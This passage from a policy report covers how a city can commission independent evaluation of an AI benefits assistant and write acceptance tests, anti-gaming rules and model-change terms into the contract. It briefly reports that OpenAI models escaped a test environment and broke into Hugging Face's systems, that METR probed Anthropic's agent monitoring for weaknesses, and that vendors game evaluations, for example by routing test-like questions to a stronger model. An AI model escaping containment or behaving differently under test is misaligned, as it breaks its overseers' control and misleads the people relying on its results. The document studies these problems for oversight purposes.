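Re-checks also require a measurement on which two honest people would agree. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology. Evaluators of frontier models, the most capable AI models, have no such common method. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who use different scoring rules and ideas of what counts as dangerous. If two of them disagree about a model, a regulator can't easily tell whether one was lenient or they used different methods.

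The city's test is much closer to the pollution case, because the evaluator marks answers to fixed questions under written rules. An evaluator who wanted to pass an assistant that is wrong 4% of the time would have to mark as correct about 41 of the roughly 63 wrong answers in the sample of 1,570. If a second team re-marked a random fifth of the sample, it would find about eight of those 41, and it would miss all of them only about once in 10,000 tests.

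Milder leniency is harder to catch. If an evaluator overlooked only nine wrong answers, enough to pass an assistant at 2%, the second team would find none of these about 13% of the time. If it found one or two, the evaluator could call them honest mistakes. The city could therefore also mix in 50 replies that it knows to be wrong. An evaluator that overlooks nine of 31 real errors would probably miss about 15 of the 50. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hidden tests of this kind, an idea they take from forensic science. The planted replies have to look genuine, so the city should pass on the assistant's records itself and create matching records for the planted replies.

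Random assignment needs enough evaluators to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and more firms volunteered for the new system than it could use. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, mostly in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Many of them know staff at the companies they evaluate. The city needs people who know benefits rules, so it could also choose among welfare-advice charities and the benefits offices of other cities.

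Access is the biggest difference between auditing a factory and evaluating an AI system. An auditor inside a factory can take a sample, while an AI evaluator may need the vendor to provide the system, the computers to run it and the records. Even in Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that a plant could run its filters properly just for that day. An AI vendor can similarly supply a better version for the test, and changing who picks and pays the evaluator doesn't prevent this.

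### Outside evaluation of AI companies in 2026

Most outside evaluation of leading AI companies is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) found that developers negotiated a separate and usually confidential contract with each evaluator. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Some developers updated the model during the test, invalidating earlier results, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy. Funding came partly from developers and partly from philanthropy. But even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs the developer's cooperation to see the next model, so the evaluator may be tempted to soften its criticism.

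Developers have since begun to allow embedded assessments, in which evaluators typically work in the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two pilots, both involving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

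The other pilot followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't run the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

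In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access similar to that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues object that the developers still control the terms, and report that tensions have already arisen over what evaluators may publish.

Control over equipment and access can matter as much as money to an evaluator's independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, data or access to models were at most partly independent. A provider can withdraw free credits at any time, which gives it some influence over an evaluator that can't afford to replace them.

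### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's next assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, went much further than the pilots. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two to three full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

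Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

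That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research would help rivals do the same, which would hurt Anthropic's business and possibly safety. But Anthropic itself decided which passages the reason covered. Readers can't see the evidence and have to trust METR's interpretation of it, although METR says the evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

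METR's own rights limited the damage. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If METR hadn't had these rights, readers might have thought that the published evidence was all it had.

There is also little sign that Anthropic used its rights to suppress criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set. METR (2026) had already said publicly in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

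A smaller review in October had stricter formal terms, because Anthropic could have blocked publication completely, but the company redacted nothing. For that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In the November assessment, METR saw far more but had to leave out most of its best evidence. Deeper access may often come with such limits, because a company will show outsiders its most sensitive information more readily if it can stop them from publishing it.

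Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes much the same arrangement. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet that standard, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and decides what they may publish about its internal data.

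### Compulsory audits in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier AI to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" (SB 315, enacted in July 2026, quoted by Charnock and colleagues). The audits concern catastrophic risks, so the city can't use them to check whether an assistant gives correct answers about housing support. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law doesn't name an authority to decide who qualifies.

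This is close to Gujarat's system before the experiment, when plants had to be audited every year and hired their own auditors, under rules meant to keep the auditors honest. AI developers may behave better than textile plants because they have more public reputation to lose. But if the developer pays the auditor, "financially independent" can hardly mean more than that the auditor has other sources of income. Illinois could fix this without changing what the audit covers. It could assign auditors from an approved list, set their fees, and have a second auditor repeat part of the work.

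Under California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, organisations can apply for official status as independent verification organisations if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. The law doesn't require anyone to hire one, but it could still be more useful to the city than the Illinois law, because an official list would make it easier to find a qualified evaluator.

Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay compulsory fees into a shared fund. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a written plan of what they would test, and the fund's administrator would choose among them. A company couldn't pick its own evaluator, but it could object to one that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications. The assignment and central payment resemble those used in Gujarat. A separate oversight body would add spot checks. Most of the institutions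 in the plan don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues also see dangers in letting companies pay their own auditors, but they don't recommend any one alternative because there is so little evidence.

That caution makes sense for a national system, which would be hard to undo. A city can try it in a single contract. Its audit office, which had no part in choosing the assistant, could approve three or four evaluators, draw one at random and pay it a fixed fee from its own budget. Marking the 3,440 answers in the full test takes about 1,150 hours, or $57,000 at $50 an hour, and re-marking a fifth of them adds about $11,500. If an evaluator offers to do the job for $25,000, which would pay for less than half of the marking at that rate, the city should ask whether it plans to skip some answers.

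### Terms for the evaluator

The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND and six other organisations founded in December 2025, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, an evaluator needs at least open-ended access to query the system, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time. It must also control the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented.

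These conditions suit the city's evaluator too, but a contract has to be more specific. The vendor must sign the terms as well as the evaluator, since many of them bind the vendor:

> 1. **Access.** The Vendor shall give the Evaluator the version of the assistant that residents use, and shall give the City the records of how it reached each answer. If the Vendor refuses a request, it shall give its reasons in writing within two working days, and a neutral person chosen in advance by both parties shall decide.
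> 2. **Time.** The Evaluator has eight weeks, not counting days when the assistant is unavailable.
> 3. **Conflicts.** Before its appointment, the Evaluator shall disclose any payments, shares, free services or advisory work that it, its staff on the test or their immediate families have had from any bidder in the past three years. Nobody may work on the test if they or their immediate family hold shares in a bidder. The Evaluator shall not sell the Vendor advice on correcting the faults it finds.
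> 4. **Rotation.** The Evaluator may run at most three tests of the Vendor's systems in a row. Its staff on the test may not work for the Vendor for 12 months afterwards.
> 5. **Legal protection.** The Vendor shall not sue the Evaluator or cut off its access for good-faith testing within the agreed plan. This does not protect careless handling of confidential data.
> 6. **Reporting.** The Evaluator shall send its findings to the City and the Vendor on the same day, and may publish them once the City has made its decision. It may report that the assistant passed, failed or could not be judged because the evidence was insufficient. Its fee is the same in each case.
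> 7. **Redactions.** The Vendor may redact only personal data, source code, system instructions and details that would help an attacker. It may not redact failure counts, wrong answers or conclusions. The Evaluator shall mark each redaction and state whether any conclusion depends on it.

Eight weeks is long for an AI evaluation, but marking alone takes most of it. Six advisers working in pairs, 35 hours a week each, would need between five and six weeks to mark 3,440 answers. In one week they could mark only 630. To keep the buyer's risk below 5% with that few answers, the city could allow at most six failures, and an assistant with a 1% error rate would then fail the test about 44% of the time. A vendor with a good system therefore has its own reason to agree to a longer test.

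The conflicts clause covers money the evaluator received before its appointment, because disclosing it after the results is too late, as happened with OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark. The ban on selling advice follows the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stops financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, since those services can bring in more money than the audit.

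Rotation is probably the weakest of the seven terms. Gujarat limited auditors to three years at a plant, and 29% of audits still contained false reports of compliance. A new evaluator also has to learn the system from scratch. Rotation stops an evaluator from counting on one vendor's business indefinitely, but if the city has to drop a term to attract evaluators, it should drop rotation before the re-marking.

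Researchers who probe AI models sometimes lose their access or face legal threats, as Adan and colleagues note. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for evaluators who work in good faith and follow established good practice. Here the agreed plan sets that standard, so it should list the methods the evaluator may use, including attempts to provoke bad answers, so that the vendor can't later describe one of them as an attack.

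Letting the evaluator report insufficient evidence removes one reason for a vendor to withhold records. If the evaluator could report only a pass or a fail, a vendor might withhold the records of a few hundred answers and argue that nobody had proved those answers wrong. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues recommend treating insufficient evidence as a valid finding. The city should go further and refuse to accept the assistant until the vendor supplies the missing evidence.

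The redaction clause is much narrower than Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information. The city can insist on this because the share of wrong answers about benefits is not a trade secret. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrow redaction right for frontier developers too, with the evaluator keeping editorial control. A vendor should still be able to point out factual mistakes before publication. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and said so in the published review. Disclosing such changes is a good rule for the city's evaluator too. As a further safeguard, the evaluator can read the full text and comment on what the company wants to remove, as METR did in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

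Evaluators also have to protect what they receive. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. The city's evaluator will hold the sealed questions and reference answers, which a dishonest vendor would want. The city should therefore hand over this material only when the test begins, keep the reserve questions itself, and require the evaluator to report any break-in within a day.

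## Writing the acceptance test into the contract

The city has a requirement, a sealed test and an evaluator, but they don't bind the vendor until a contract ties them to payment. The contract also has to cover what happens if the assistant passes and the city later finds the pass was worthless.

### What acceptance changes in law

Acceptance is when a buyer agrees, in words or by its conduct, to take what the vendor has delivered. Until then, the buyer can usually refuse a product that falls short and keep its money. Afterwards, it normally has to pay, and if the product falls short, it must prove a claim for compensation.

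In the United States, the rules for sales of goods are in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that every state except Louisiana has adopted. A buyer may normally inspect goods before paying and may reject them if they fail "in any respect" to match the contract. The buyer must reject them within a reasonable time and tell the seller, who often gets a chance to fix the problem. A buyer that waits too long, or treats the goods as its own, has accepted them.

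The buyer can still revoke its acceptance, but only if the defect substantially impairs the value of the goods to that buyer. The buyer must also have accepted the goods because it reasonably expected a repair that never came, because the defect was hard to discover, or because the seller's assurances misled it. An assistant that passed the acceptance test because the questions had leaked could well meet these conditions. But the buyer must act before the goods change substantially for reasons other than the defect, and a vendor that updates its model every few weeks could argue that this has already happened.

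These rules may well not cover an assistant that runs on the vendor's servers. Article 2 applies to movable goods. US courts have often treated packaged software as goods, but a city that subscribes to a hosted assistant is mostly buying a service. When a contract mixes goods and services, courts usually ask which predominates. Under the general contract law that covers services, a buyer usually can't refuse all payment over a small shortfall. A judge might well consider an error rate of 2.3% a small shortfall when the limit is 2%, so the city should write its own rejection and revocation rights into the contract.

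Federal agencies have standard terms for commercial purchases, including services, that let the government test what the contractor delivers and require the contractor to repair or redo it at no extra cost. If that doesn't fix the problem, the government can seek a lower price. Under a separate clause for fixed-price supplies, acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud, gross mistakes that amount to fraud, or anything else the contract specifies. Accidental contamination is not fraud, and lawyers could argue about whether it is a hidden defect, so the contract should name it as a ground for reopening acceptance.

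Under English law, a business that has accepted goods can claim damages but generally can't return them unless the contract allows it (Sale of Goods Act 1979). In Germany, a customer can't refuse custom-built work over trivial defects. But the Federal Court of Justice held in 2006 that supplying software over the internet is mainly a form of rental. The provider must then keep the software fit for use throughout the contract, and the fee falls automatically while the software is seriously defective.

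The European Commission hosts model contractual clauses for public bodies that buy AI, updated in March 2025. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version requires the supplier to reach the accuracy levels that the parties write into an annex, where the city's limits would go. But the clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract, so a buyer that relies on them alone has no acceptance test.

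Whichever law applies, the city should define acceptance itself. Vendors' standard terms often treat a product as accepted if the buyer starts using it or doesn't object within a set period, such as 30 days. Six advisers need more than five weeks to mark the city's full test, so under a 30-day limit the city would be treated as having accepted the assistant before they finished. A small pilot with real residents could also count as use, and therefore as acceptance. The city's contract should say that only a signed certificate counts as acceptance.

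### The requirement, the test and the version

The parts of a contract can conflict, so contracts usually rank them. In the March draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), GSA, the federal purchasing agency, placed its AI clause in the schedule of supplies and services. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that this schedule outranks every other part of the contract, including the vendor's commercial terms. The city can likewise rank the behavioural requirement first, the test plan second, and the vendor's proposal and online terms last.

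Under that ranking, a vendor could fail the test and still claim payment. The assistant passes if it gets at most 22 of 1,570 answers materially wrong, or 1.4%. If it gets 28 wrong, or 1.8%, it fails, but the vendor could argue that it has met the 2% requirement, which ranks higher. The contract should therefore make payment depend on the test, and breach depend on whether the true error rate is above 2%.

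| Materially wrong answers out of 1,570 | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 to 22 | The assistant passes this part of the test |
| 23 to 41 | The city need not accept or pay, but has not shown a breach |
| 42 or more | The city also has good evidence of a breach |

An assistant with a true error rate of exactly 2% would get 42 or more answers wrong in fewer than 5% of tests. Acceptance therefore matters when the result falls between 22 and 42 errors. A result of 30 errors is enough to refuse the assistant before acceptance, but would not prove much in a claim for damages afterwards.

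The contract must also identify exactly what the evaluator tested. A product name is too vague. Zava gives a more precise example, Anthropic's "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", which ends in a date, but even that identifies only the underlying model. The assistant's behaviour also depends on the vendor's instructions to the model, the documents it searches, its tools and settings, and any rule that sends some questions to a different model. The vendor should list all of these in a schedule and sign it on the day of the test.

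Zava recommends testing the service that users will have, because a demonstration on a separate connection to the model may not show how that service behaves. Shumaker similarly recommends testing on the equipment that the buyer will use after launch, and requiring a pass before the system goes live. The contract can name the evaluator and set a period for the test. M-25-22, the procurement memo from the Executive Office of the President, requires vendors to give federal agencies the access and time they need for an independent evaluation.

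The law firm Wiggin (2025) advises against one-off pass/fail tests for AI, because the same input can produce different outputs, and prefers metrics based on thresholds. This is a good objection to a test that requires ten right answers out of ten. But payment must eventually depend on a yes-or-no result, and the city's test bases that result on an acceptance number, which is itself a threshold and already allows for chance, so the objection is much weaker there.

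### Retests, cure and remedies

Most vendors will want a chance to fix a system that fails. The city should allow only one retest, with new questions, because the odds of passing by luck rise with every attempt. The contract should also require the vendor to explain what it changed. The city can reasonably refuse a retest if the vendor changed nothing, because only the questions would be different.

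The length of the cure period depends on the city as well as the vendor. The reserve questions don't have reference answers yet, and six advisers would need almost six weeks to write them for 3,700 questions. A six-week cure period lets the vendor repair the assistant while the advisers write. With two eight-week tests, the whole process could take 22 weeks. Few small vendors can wait that long for any money, so the city could pay part of the price on delivery and recover it if the assistant fails twice.

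After a second failure, the city needs to be able either to reject the assistant and terminate the contract or to accept only the part that works. The UCC similarly lets a buyer accept some units of a delivery and reject the rest. If the assistant meets every limit except the one for parents who share custody, the city could send those parents to its staff and pay a lower fee.

Lowering the price gradually as the error rate rises has two problems, though it sounds fairer. First, the measured rate varies by chance. At a true error rate of 2%, its standard error is about 0.35 percentage points, so if the city deducted $10,000 for every tenth of a point, chance alone would typically move the price by about $35,000. Second, the vendor can pay to break the limit. A vendor that saves $150,000 by leaving the assistant at 3%, one point over the limit, will accept a $100,000 deduction. Price reductions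 work better for problems such as slow replies, where residents lose little.

Remedies also determine whether gaming is profitable. In the earlier example, a vendor with an even chance of getting caught would profit from gaming unless it stood to lose more than $500,000. Vendors' contracts commonly limit their liability to one year's fees. If the annual fee were $400,000, that limit would be too low to make gaming unprofitable.

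The city can't just add a $1 million fine, because US courts generally won't enforce an agreed sum that is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of loss, and English courts reject sums out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest. A refund of the year's fees plus the cost of the spoiled test is easier to defend. The test's reference answers and marking cost about $119,000, which brings the total to $519,000, just enough to deter the vendor in the example. The liability limit should therefore not apply to deliberate gaming.

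### Test material in training, and the right to look

Procurement guidance in files posted by the ACLU (2025), a US civil liberties organisation, has agencies check for overfitting to known test data and ensure that vendors don't train directly on it. A contract can include a warranty in which the vendor promises that it has not trained directly on that data.

If the warranty only rules out training "directly" on the sealed questions, a vendor could still train on versions rewritten by another model, or put the answers in the assistant's instructions or search documents. The warranty should cover any use of the sealed questions, their answers or material derived from them, and should expressly allow use of the 500 practice questions.

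Most vendors can't honestly promise this about a model that another company trained. They can promise it for their own staff and subcontractors, and they can promise to ask the developer and pass on its answer. If sealed questions got into the assistant by accident, the result should be void and the city should test again on fresh questions. If the vendor put them there knowingly, the city should be able to terminate the contract and claim the refund.

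A warranty is of little use if nobody can check it. Wiggin observes that full transparency can conflict with a supplier's intellectual property, so the parties often agree on limited audit rights. Here the evaluator needs the vendor's tuning data for this assistant, the record of every version the vendor ran against the practice questions, and the logs of who saw the sealed questions, but not the model's weights. The contract could allow an audit only after a specific sign, such as a match with the planted answers in the sealed file, so that the vendor doesn't face repeated searches.

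Under M-25-22, federal contracts must set out the vendor's own testing and validation procedures, and must not stop an agency from sharing internally how the vendor tests or what it found. The city should ask for both terms, since another department may be about to buy the same assistant.

### When the test itself is faulty

Sometimes the city will have made a mistake in the test. Re-marking corrects for wrong reference answers, but not for questions that have no clear answer. The evaluator should replace each of those with a question picked at random from the reserve.

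Simply deleting bad questions would weaken the test. If the evaluator removed 40 of the 1,570 questions and kept the acceptance number at 22, the buyer's risk would rise from 5% to about 6.5%. That increase is tolerable once, but a vendor could keep looking for more questions to have deleted.

A test with too many faulty questions isn't worth patching, so the contract could void it if more than 5% turn out to be faulty. A void test shouldn't use up the vendor's retest, and the city should pay for the replacement. The test must also be void when the faults helped the vendor. If the reference answers for housing support were a year out of date and the assistant passed by giving the old figures, the city must be able to withdraw the pass. To be fair to the vendor, this right needs a time limit.

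### Forbidding gaming in general terms

No list of forbidden tricks will be complete, as the computer industry learned from database benchmarks. In 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database mainly to raise its score on a benchmark published by the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Oracle replied, with some justification, that it had followed the rules as written, which didn't mention such features.

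Later that year the TPC banned "benchmark specials", which it defined as any product, technology or pricing whose primary purpose is to improve benchmark results without a corresponding use in the real world. The rules list signs to look for, including whether the vendor documents and supports the feature, whether customers use it, and whether it exploits the limited nature of the benchmark. No single sign is decisive. The TPC weighs the evidence as a whole and doesn't need certainty.

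The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes tests of processor speed, requires that an optimisation improve performance for a class of programs larger than a single SPEC benchmark. In 2024 SPEC applied this principle to an Intel compiler, software that translates program code into processor instructions, and found that it used advance knowledge of one benchmark's code and data to make a narrowly applicable optimisation. SPEC attached a notice to more than 2,600 published results that used the compiler, and stopped publishing results that relied on the optimisation.

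SPEC's rule suits AI better than the TPC's, because a buyer can rarely prove what a vendor's "primary purpose" was. An effects rule also covers tuning that the vendor never intended as gaming. But copying SPEC's wording would be a mistake. The city wants an assistant that is unusually good at one city's benefits, and a vendor that tunes it on that city's rules has done nothing wrong, even if the tuning is useless anywhere else. The comparison has to be with the questions that residents ask:

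> The Vendor shall not use any method that improves Acceptance Test results without comparably improving answers to residents' questions under the Operating Conditions.

| What the vendor does | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tunes the assistant on the practice questions and its own similar ones | Yes, if answers to fresh questions improve too | Residents benefit |
| Stores a fixed answer to "When do payments arrive?" | Yes, while the answer is correct | Residents ask this every day |
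| Has a second model check every answer, in the test and in use | Yes | Residents get the same check |
| Sends questions that read like an exam to a stronger model | No | Residents get the weaker one |
| Adds a legal citation to every answer because the grading program rewards it | No, unless the citations help residents | The score rises and the answers don't improve |
| Submits a special version for the test, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena | No | Residents never use that version |
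| Makes the assistant decline every hard question | The rule doesn't settle it | The assistant behaves the same way in use |

The last row shows a case that this kind of rule misses. The rule detects differences between the test and real use, but a vendor that exploits a badly written requirement does so in both, and only the separate limit on refusals stops that.

"Comparable" is vague, and honest vendors may object to it. The city can reduce the uncertainty by putting the examples in the contract and letting a vendor ask for a ruling on a technique before the test. The city should also bear the burden of proof. That burden is fairly hard to meet with scores alone, because two sets of 1,570 questions are barely enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%. A rule that treats exam-like questions differently is much easier to find in the assistant's configuration, which is another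 reason for the audit right.

### When the vendor changes the model

The tested version won't last the whole contract, because vendors replace models to cut costs or improve quality, and developers retire old ones. Shumaker writes that many deals fail over updates, since vendors want to make them continuously while customers want stability. Shumaker suggests allowing an update only if the system still meets the agreed thresholds.

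As Zava describes paragraph (i) of the final GSA clause, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to give the government access to both the old model and its successor before replacing the old one. This overlap must last at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The contractor must also report any material change that makes the system less truthful or weakens its safeguards within seven days of identifying it. Because the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the problem, users may already have had bad answers for weeks.

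The GSA's March draft already had the same two periods and the same "reasonable effort" qualifier as the June draft, so contractors gained little on this point, although the law firm PilieroMazza (2026) described the June access terms as far less burdensome. Contractors also had little to complain about, because a vendor that tries and fails to provide the overlap has still complied.

The periods are also too short for the city's full test of 3,440 answers. Six advisers mark about 630 answers a week, so the test would take them about 38 days. They could mark about 2,700 answers in 30 days and 1,350 in 15 days, and 1,350 is slightly too few to test even the overall limit alone. The city could ask for 45 days for a major version. For a minor version, it could use a smaller test of 950 answers, which the system passes if at most 13 are materially wrong. This test takes about 11 days and has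 a 10% risk of wrongly passing a version and a 10% risk of wrongly failing one. In both cases, the reference answers have to be ready before the period starts.

Access to a new model doesn't by itself give the buyer a right to refuse it. M-25-22 goes further by encouraging agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor go back to the previous version if the new one fails. It also encourages them to reward good performance through the contract. Agencies don't have to do any of this. A city can draw on both federal texts, combining the overlap from the GSA clause with the performance condition from M-25-22.

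A buyer can return to the old version only while it is still available. Zava reports that on 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers it would retire a Claude model on 30 November, which gave them 61 days. Where a third party controls the retirement, the GSA clause requires only that the contractor pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor. The buyer would then have about 54 days, which is enough to run the city's full test but leaves little time to find another model if the successor fails. The contract therefore needs a fallback, such as a second model that has already passed or a right to suspend the assistant and stop paying.

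Defining what counts as a change matters as much as setting the deadline. A new model, new instructions or a new search method should trigger a test. Updating an income limit in the city's own documents should not trigger one, because the assistant is already required to use current rules. An urgent security fix can go live at once and be tested afterwards.

Each small test costs about $32,000 in reference answers and marking. If the city pays for every test and the vendor releases a new version each month, the city will spend about $380,000 a year. The city could instead pay for two tests a year and charge the vendor for the rest, which would give the vendor a reason to combine its updates.

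### Buyers and resellers with little leverage

Some buyers can't get any of these terms. Ho and colleagues describe a law school whose licence for a new AI platform would have banned any "test or review" of the system. The school almost signed, even though it had AI governance experts on staff. The vendor removed the ban after last-minute negotiations, and Ho and colleagues suggest that it may have been standard wording. It is therefore worth asking a vendor to remove such a ban.

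A buyer that can win only one point should insist on the right to test and to keep the results. It can then test the system before signing and decline to sign if the system fails, so it doesn't need an acceptance clause. Next, it should ask for an easy exit. Wiggin suggests short contracts, break clauses and a trial phase before the long-term service. A buyer that can leave with a month's notice needs fewer promises about future versions, if it can realistically switch. Several small cities could also buy together, which would give the vendor more reason to keep their business.

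Wiggin also notes that suppliers often promise processes, such as prompt investigations, rather than definite outcomes. A buyer that has to accept this should at least link the process to its own test, for example by requiring the vendor to investigate within five days whenever the measured error rate exceeds 2%.

Resellers have the opposite problem, because a buyer may ask them for promises they can't keep. The Coalition says the major model providers use standard terms they won't negotiate and don't sign compliance statements for individual customers. A contractor may learn that a model has changed only if the provider publishes release notes. The Coalition wanted contractors to rely on published security certificates and similar documents. It also suggested that the GSA negotiate directly with the model companies and publish a list of approved ones. A state could do the same for its cities.

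The final clause is somewhat more favourable to contractors. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, they must use best efforts when choosing and overseeing subcontractors, and can show compliance through subcontractors' statements and records of their own checks. Will adds that the June draft assigned duties according to the roles of developer and operator, while the final version passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

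Published certificates are reasonable evidence of security, but they don't show whether an assistant gives correct answers about housing support. The city should separate remedies that depend on fault from those that don't. A reseller that asked the right questions and was misled by the developer shouldn't owe damages, but it also shouldn't be paid for an assistant that fails the test. Refusal of acceptance, suspension and exit should therefore apply whoever caused the problem, while refunds beyond the unused period and other damages should require fault. The reseller can still document what it controls, including its instructions to the model and its own checks of the answers.

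### Clauses for the benefits assistant

The following clauses assume that the ten-part requirement and the evaluator's terms are already in the contract:

> 1. **Rank.** The Requirement prevails over the test plan, and both prevail over the Vendor's proposal and online terms. A pass is evidence that the assistant meets the Requirement. A fail entitles the City to refuse acceptance, whether or not it proves a breach.
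> 2. **Version.** Schedule D lists the model, instructions, documents, tools, settings and routing rules of the Tested Version. The Vendor shall sign it on the first day of the test.
> 3. **Pass rule.** The assistant passes if at most 22 of 1,570 answers are materially wrong, at most 3 of them are severely wrong, at most 9 of the 390 answers in each group are materially wrong, and refusals stay within the numbers in Schedule E.
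> 4. **Acceptance.** The City accepts the assistant only by signing a certificate, not by silence, payment or pilot use. It shall sign within ten working days of a pass.
> 5. **Retest.** After a fail, the Vendor has six weeks to correct the assistant and explain the changes. The City shall then test it once more, on unused questions.
> 6. **Second fail.** The City may reject the assistant, terminate and recover what it has paid, or accept part of the service at a reduced price agreed in writing.
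> 7. **No gaming.** The Vendor shall not use any method that improves results on the Acceptance Test without a comparable improvement in answers to residents' questions under the Operating Conditions. Schedule F gives examples. The Vendor may ask for a ruling before the test.
> 8. **Test material.** The Vendor warrants that neither it nor its subcontractors have used the sealed questions, their answers or anything derived from them to build, tune or instruct the assistant. It shall ask the model's developer whether the developer has done so and give the City the reply.
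> 9. **Records.** The Vendor shall keep its tuning data, configurations and test results for this assistant for three years. The Evaluator may inspect them in confidence if it gives written reasons to suspect a breach of clause 7 or 8.
> 10. **Faulty test.** The Evaluator shall correct wrong reference answers, re-mark every answer affected and replace unanswerable questions at random. If more than 5% of questions were faulty, the test is void, does not count as an attempt, and the City pays for another.
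> 11. **Withdrawal.** The City may withdraw acceptance within 12 months of giving it if test material had reached the assistant, the Vendor breached clause 7, or corrected marks turn the pass into a fail. Unless the breach was deliberate, the Vendor may first take one new test.
> 12. **Changes.** The Vendor shall not replace or materially change the Tested Version until the new version passes the test in Schedule G. It shall give the City access to both versions for 45 days for a major change and 15 for a minor one. Urgent security fixes may go live first.
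> 13. **Retired models.** The Vendor shall forward any retirement notice within two working days. If no replacement has passed by the retirement date, the City may suspend the assistant without charge or terminate.
> 14. **Deliberate breach.** If the Vendor knowingly breaches clause 7 or 8, the City may terminate and recover the past year's fees and the cost of the test. No limit on liability applies to this clause.

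Vendors will probably resist clause 11 most, because it leaves their revenue uncertain for a year after they pass the test. The city could shorten this to six months for a vendor that lets the evaluator inspect its tuning data before the test, since the inspection would uncover much of what the city might otherwise find later.

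## Checking that the system in use behaves as it did in the test

The city can withdraw its acceptance for up to a year, but only if it finds out that the assistant treats residents' questions differently from test questions. Car regulators took years to find out that Volkswagen's diesel cars controlled emissions differently in tests than on the road.

### Volkswagen and the road test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could detect the official laboratory test, in which a car runs on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but the software made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted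 amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in a 2014 study by mounting portable instruments on three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so it was possible to meet the limit there. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions for more than a year. In September 2015 it admitted what it had done, and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

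The European Union was already drafting an on-road test, which became binding for new models in September 2017. A car must still pass in the laboratory, but it must also stay under an emissions limit on any valid trip of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads that includes town, country and motorway driving. The rules specify which operating conditions count, in terms of temperature, altitude and driving style. The road limit was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre and later fell to 1.43 times. The remaining allowance is meant to cover errors in the portable instruments.

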